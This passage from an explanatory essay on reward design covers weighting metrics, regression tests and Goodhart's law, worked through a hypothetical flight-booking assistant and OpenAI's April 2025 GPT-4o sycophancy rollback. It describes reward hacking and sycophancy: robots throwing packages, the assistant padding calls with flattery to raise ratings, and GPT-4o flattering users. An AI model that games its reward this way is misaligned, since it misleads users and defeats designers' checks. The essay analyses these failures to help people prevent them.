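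Across four humanoid tasks, the system's robots averaged 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, an earlier method that revises rewards using only numerical statistics. Eureka's robots succeeded more often (52% against 42%), sometimes by throwing the package. Adding the video analysis to Eureka on two tasks raised its score for following instructions from 0.35 to 0.82, so most of the improvement came from the video analysis.

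The evidence is weaker because GPT-4.1 also judged how well the robots followed instructions, and the system itself used GPT-5, from the same developer. If both models miss the same fault, the score won't reflect it. Someone designing a booking system who uses a model to read conversations should have people read a sample of them too, and check where the people and the model disagree.

### Repeating the checks when something changes

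Factors that were right at launch can become wrong even if nobody changes them. The designer can catch changes of unit with a small automatic test that stores A, B and C with their correct rewards of 2.1, 2.8 and 2.4, and recalculates the rewards whenever someone changes the logs or the reward code. If the units have changed, the rewards won't match and the test will fail. If the software recalculates normalising ranges, the test should also print the resulting λ, since a single useless option can change it.

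A change in who uses the assistant matters because customers have different exchange rates, and it can also distort the metrics. Customers who give up halfway may leave no rating, so an update that drives away the unhappiest ones can raise average satisfaction. Knox and colleagues describe a similar problem with self-driving cars in California, where companies report how often a safety driver takes over. Drivers who take over more readily prevent collisions but make this figure look worse, so it is more informative alongside the number of collisions. The booking designer should likewise look at ratings alongside the share of customers who give up.

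Each new model needs its own checks even if the reward is the same, because it may be better at exploiting weaknesses in the metrics. It can also inherit habits from old training data. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of the goblins. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 included many examples with the creature words, and the model mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For the booking assistant, correcting λ won't remove a habit from the conversations used to train the next version.

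### When training pushes a metric too far

People can state a trade-off only for the kinds of behaviour they have seen. In the booking company's old logs, a higher rating nearly always meant a better flight, so customers who accepted five more minutes for a rating point had a better flight in mind. Training favours the easiest way to raise the rating, which may not involve finding a better flight.

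Suppose the assistant discovers that each minute of flattery raises the rating by 0.25 points, up to the maximum of 5, without changing the trip. At λ = 0.2, a minute costs less than it earns. The assistant therefore adds four minutes of flattery to B:

| Behaviour | Rating | Rating the trip deserves | Minutes | Reward | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
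| B with flattery | 5.0 | 4.0 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The reward rises by 0.2 while the value falls by 0.8. The exchange rate between minutes and good trips was correct, but a rating point no longer corresponds to the same improvement in the trip.

Raising λ helps only if flattery has a small effect on the rating. At λ = 0.3, flattery no longer increases the total reward, and B still wins. But if a minute of flattery raised the rating by 0.5 points, λ would have to exceed 0.5 to discourage it, and the hasty C would then beat B. The designer would have to change the metric instead, for instance by asking for a rating after the trip.

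Knox and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They distinguish outcomes people want for their own sake from habits that usually go along with good results. If a reward contains only wanted outcomes with the right weights, trading some of one for more of another can raise the overall value, whereas rewarding a habit can lower it. At least 13 of the 19 driving publications rewarded habits, such as staying near the centre of the lane. The developers of a racing agent reported that it failed to take the best line partly because it was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track. A penalty for changing lanes could discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

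Even an accurate metric can move outside the range in which people judged it. Someone who traded waiting time against rating points for waits of 3 to 12 minutes has given no opinion about a 40-minute wait. The designer should record the range each metric covered when people were asked, and ask again if training takes the agent outside it. Tracking something the reward doesn't contain, such as complaints after the trip, also helps. If ratings and complaints both rise, the designer should suspect the ratings and stop training on them.

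### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the models' behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

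Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it individually, but such changes can still do harm in combination. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, a new feedback signal adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer, and another change adds 0.3. The honest answer still wins by 0.2 or 0.3 points with either change alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.1 with both. A designer who adjusts several signals therefore has to test the combination, and test it again with each signal removed.

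OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI says such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The new signal rewarded the same ratings, so the trial was a poor check on it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

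OpenAI's account establishes that the company added a feedback signal, that it combines signals by weight, and that the updated model was more sycophantic. OpenAI believes the new signal weakened the primary one, but presents this as an early assessment. The company doesn't publish the weights, say what the primary signal measured, or explain how it combined the signals. It may have lowered the primary signal's weight, or kept that weight and added a new signal large enough to outweigh it. It also reports no training run without the feedback signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from that signal rather than from memory or the new data.

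The account also leaves open whether a smaller weight would have been enough. If thumbs-up ratings reward agreement only a little, a lower weight might let the primary signal outweigh them again. If agreement is the easiest way to earn them, the metric has to change, as with the flattery in the booking example. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, suggests that the company saw a fault in the metric too. In a passage copied to OpenAI's forum, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to collect feedback differently and weight long-term satisfaction heavily. After the episode, it also committed to blocking a release if testers' impressions are poor, even when the numbers look good.
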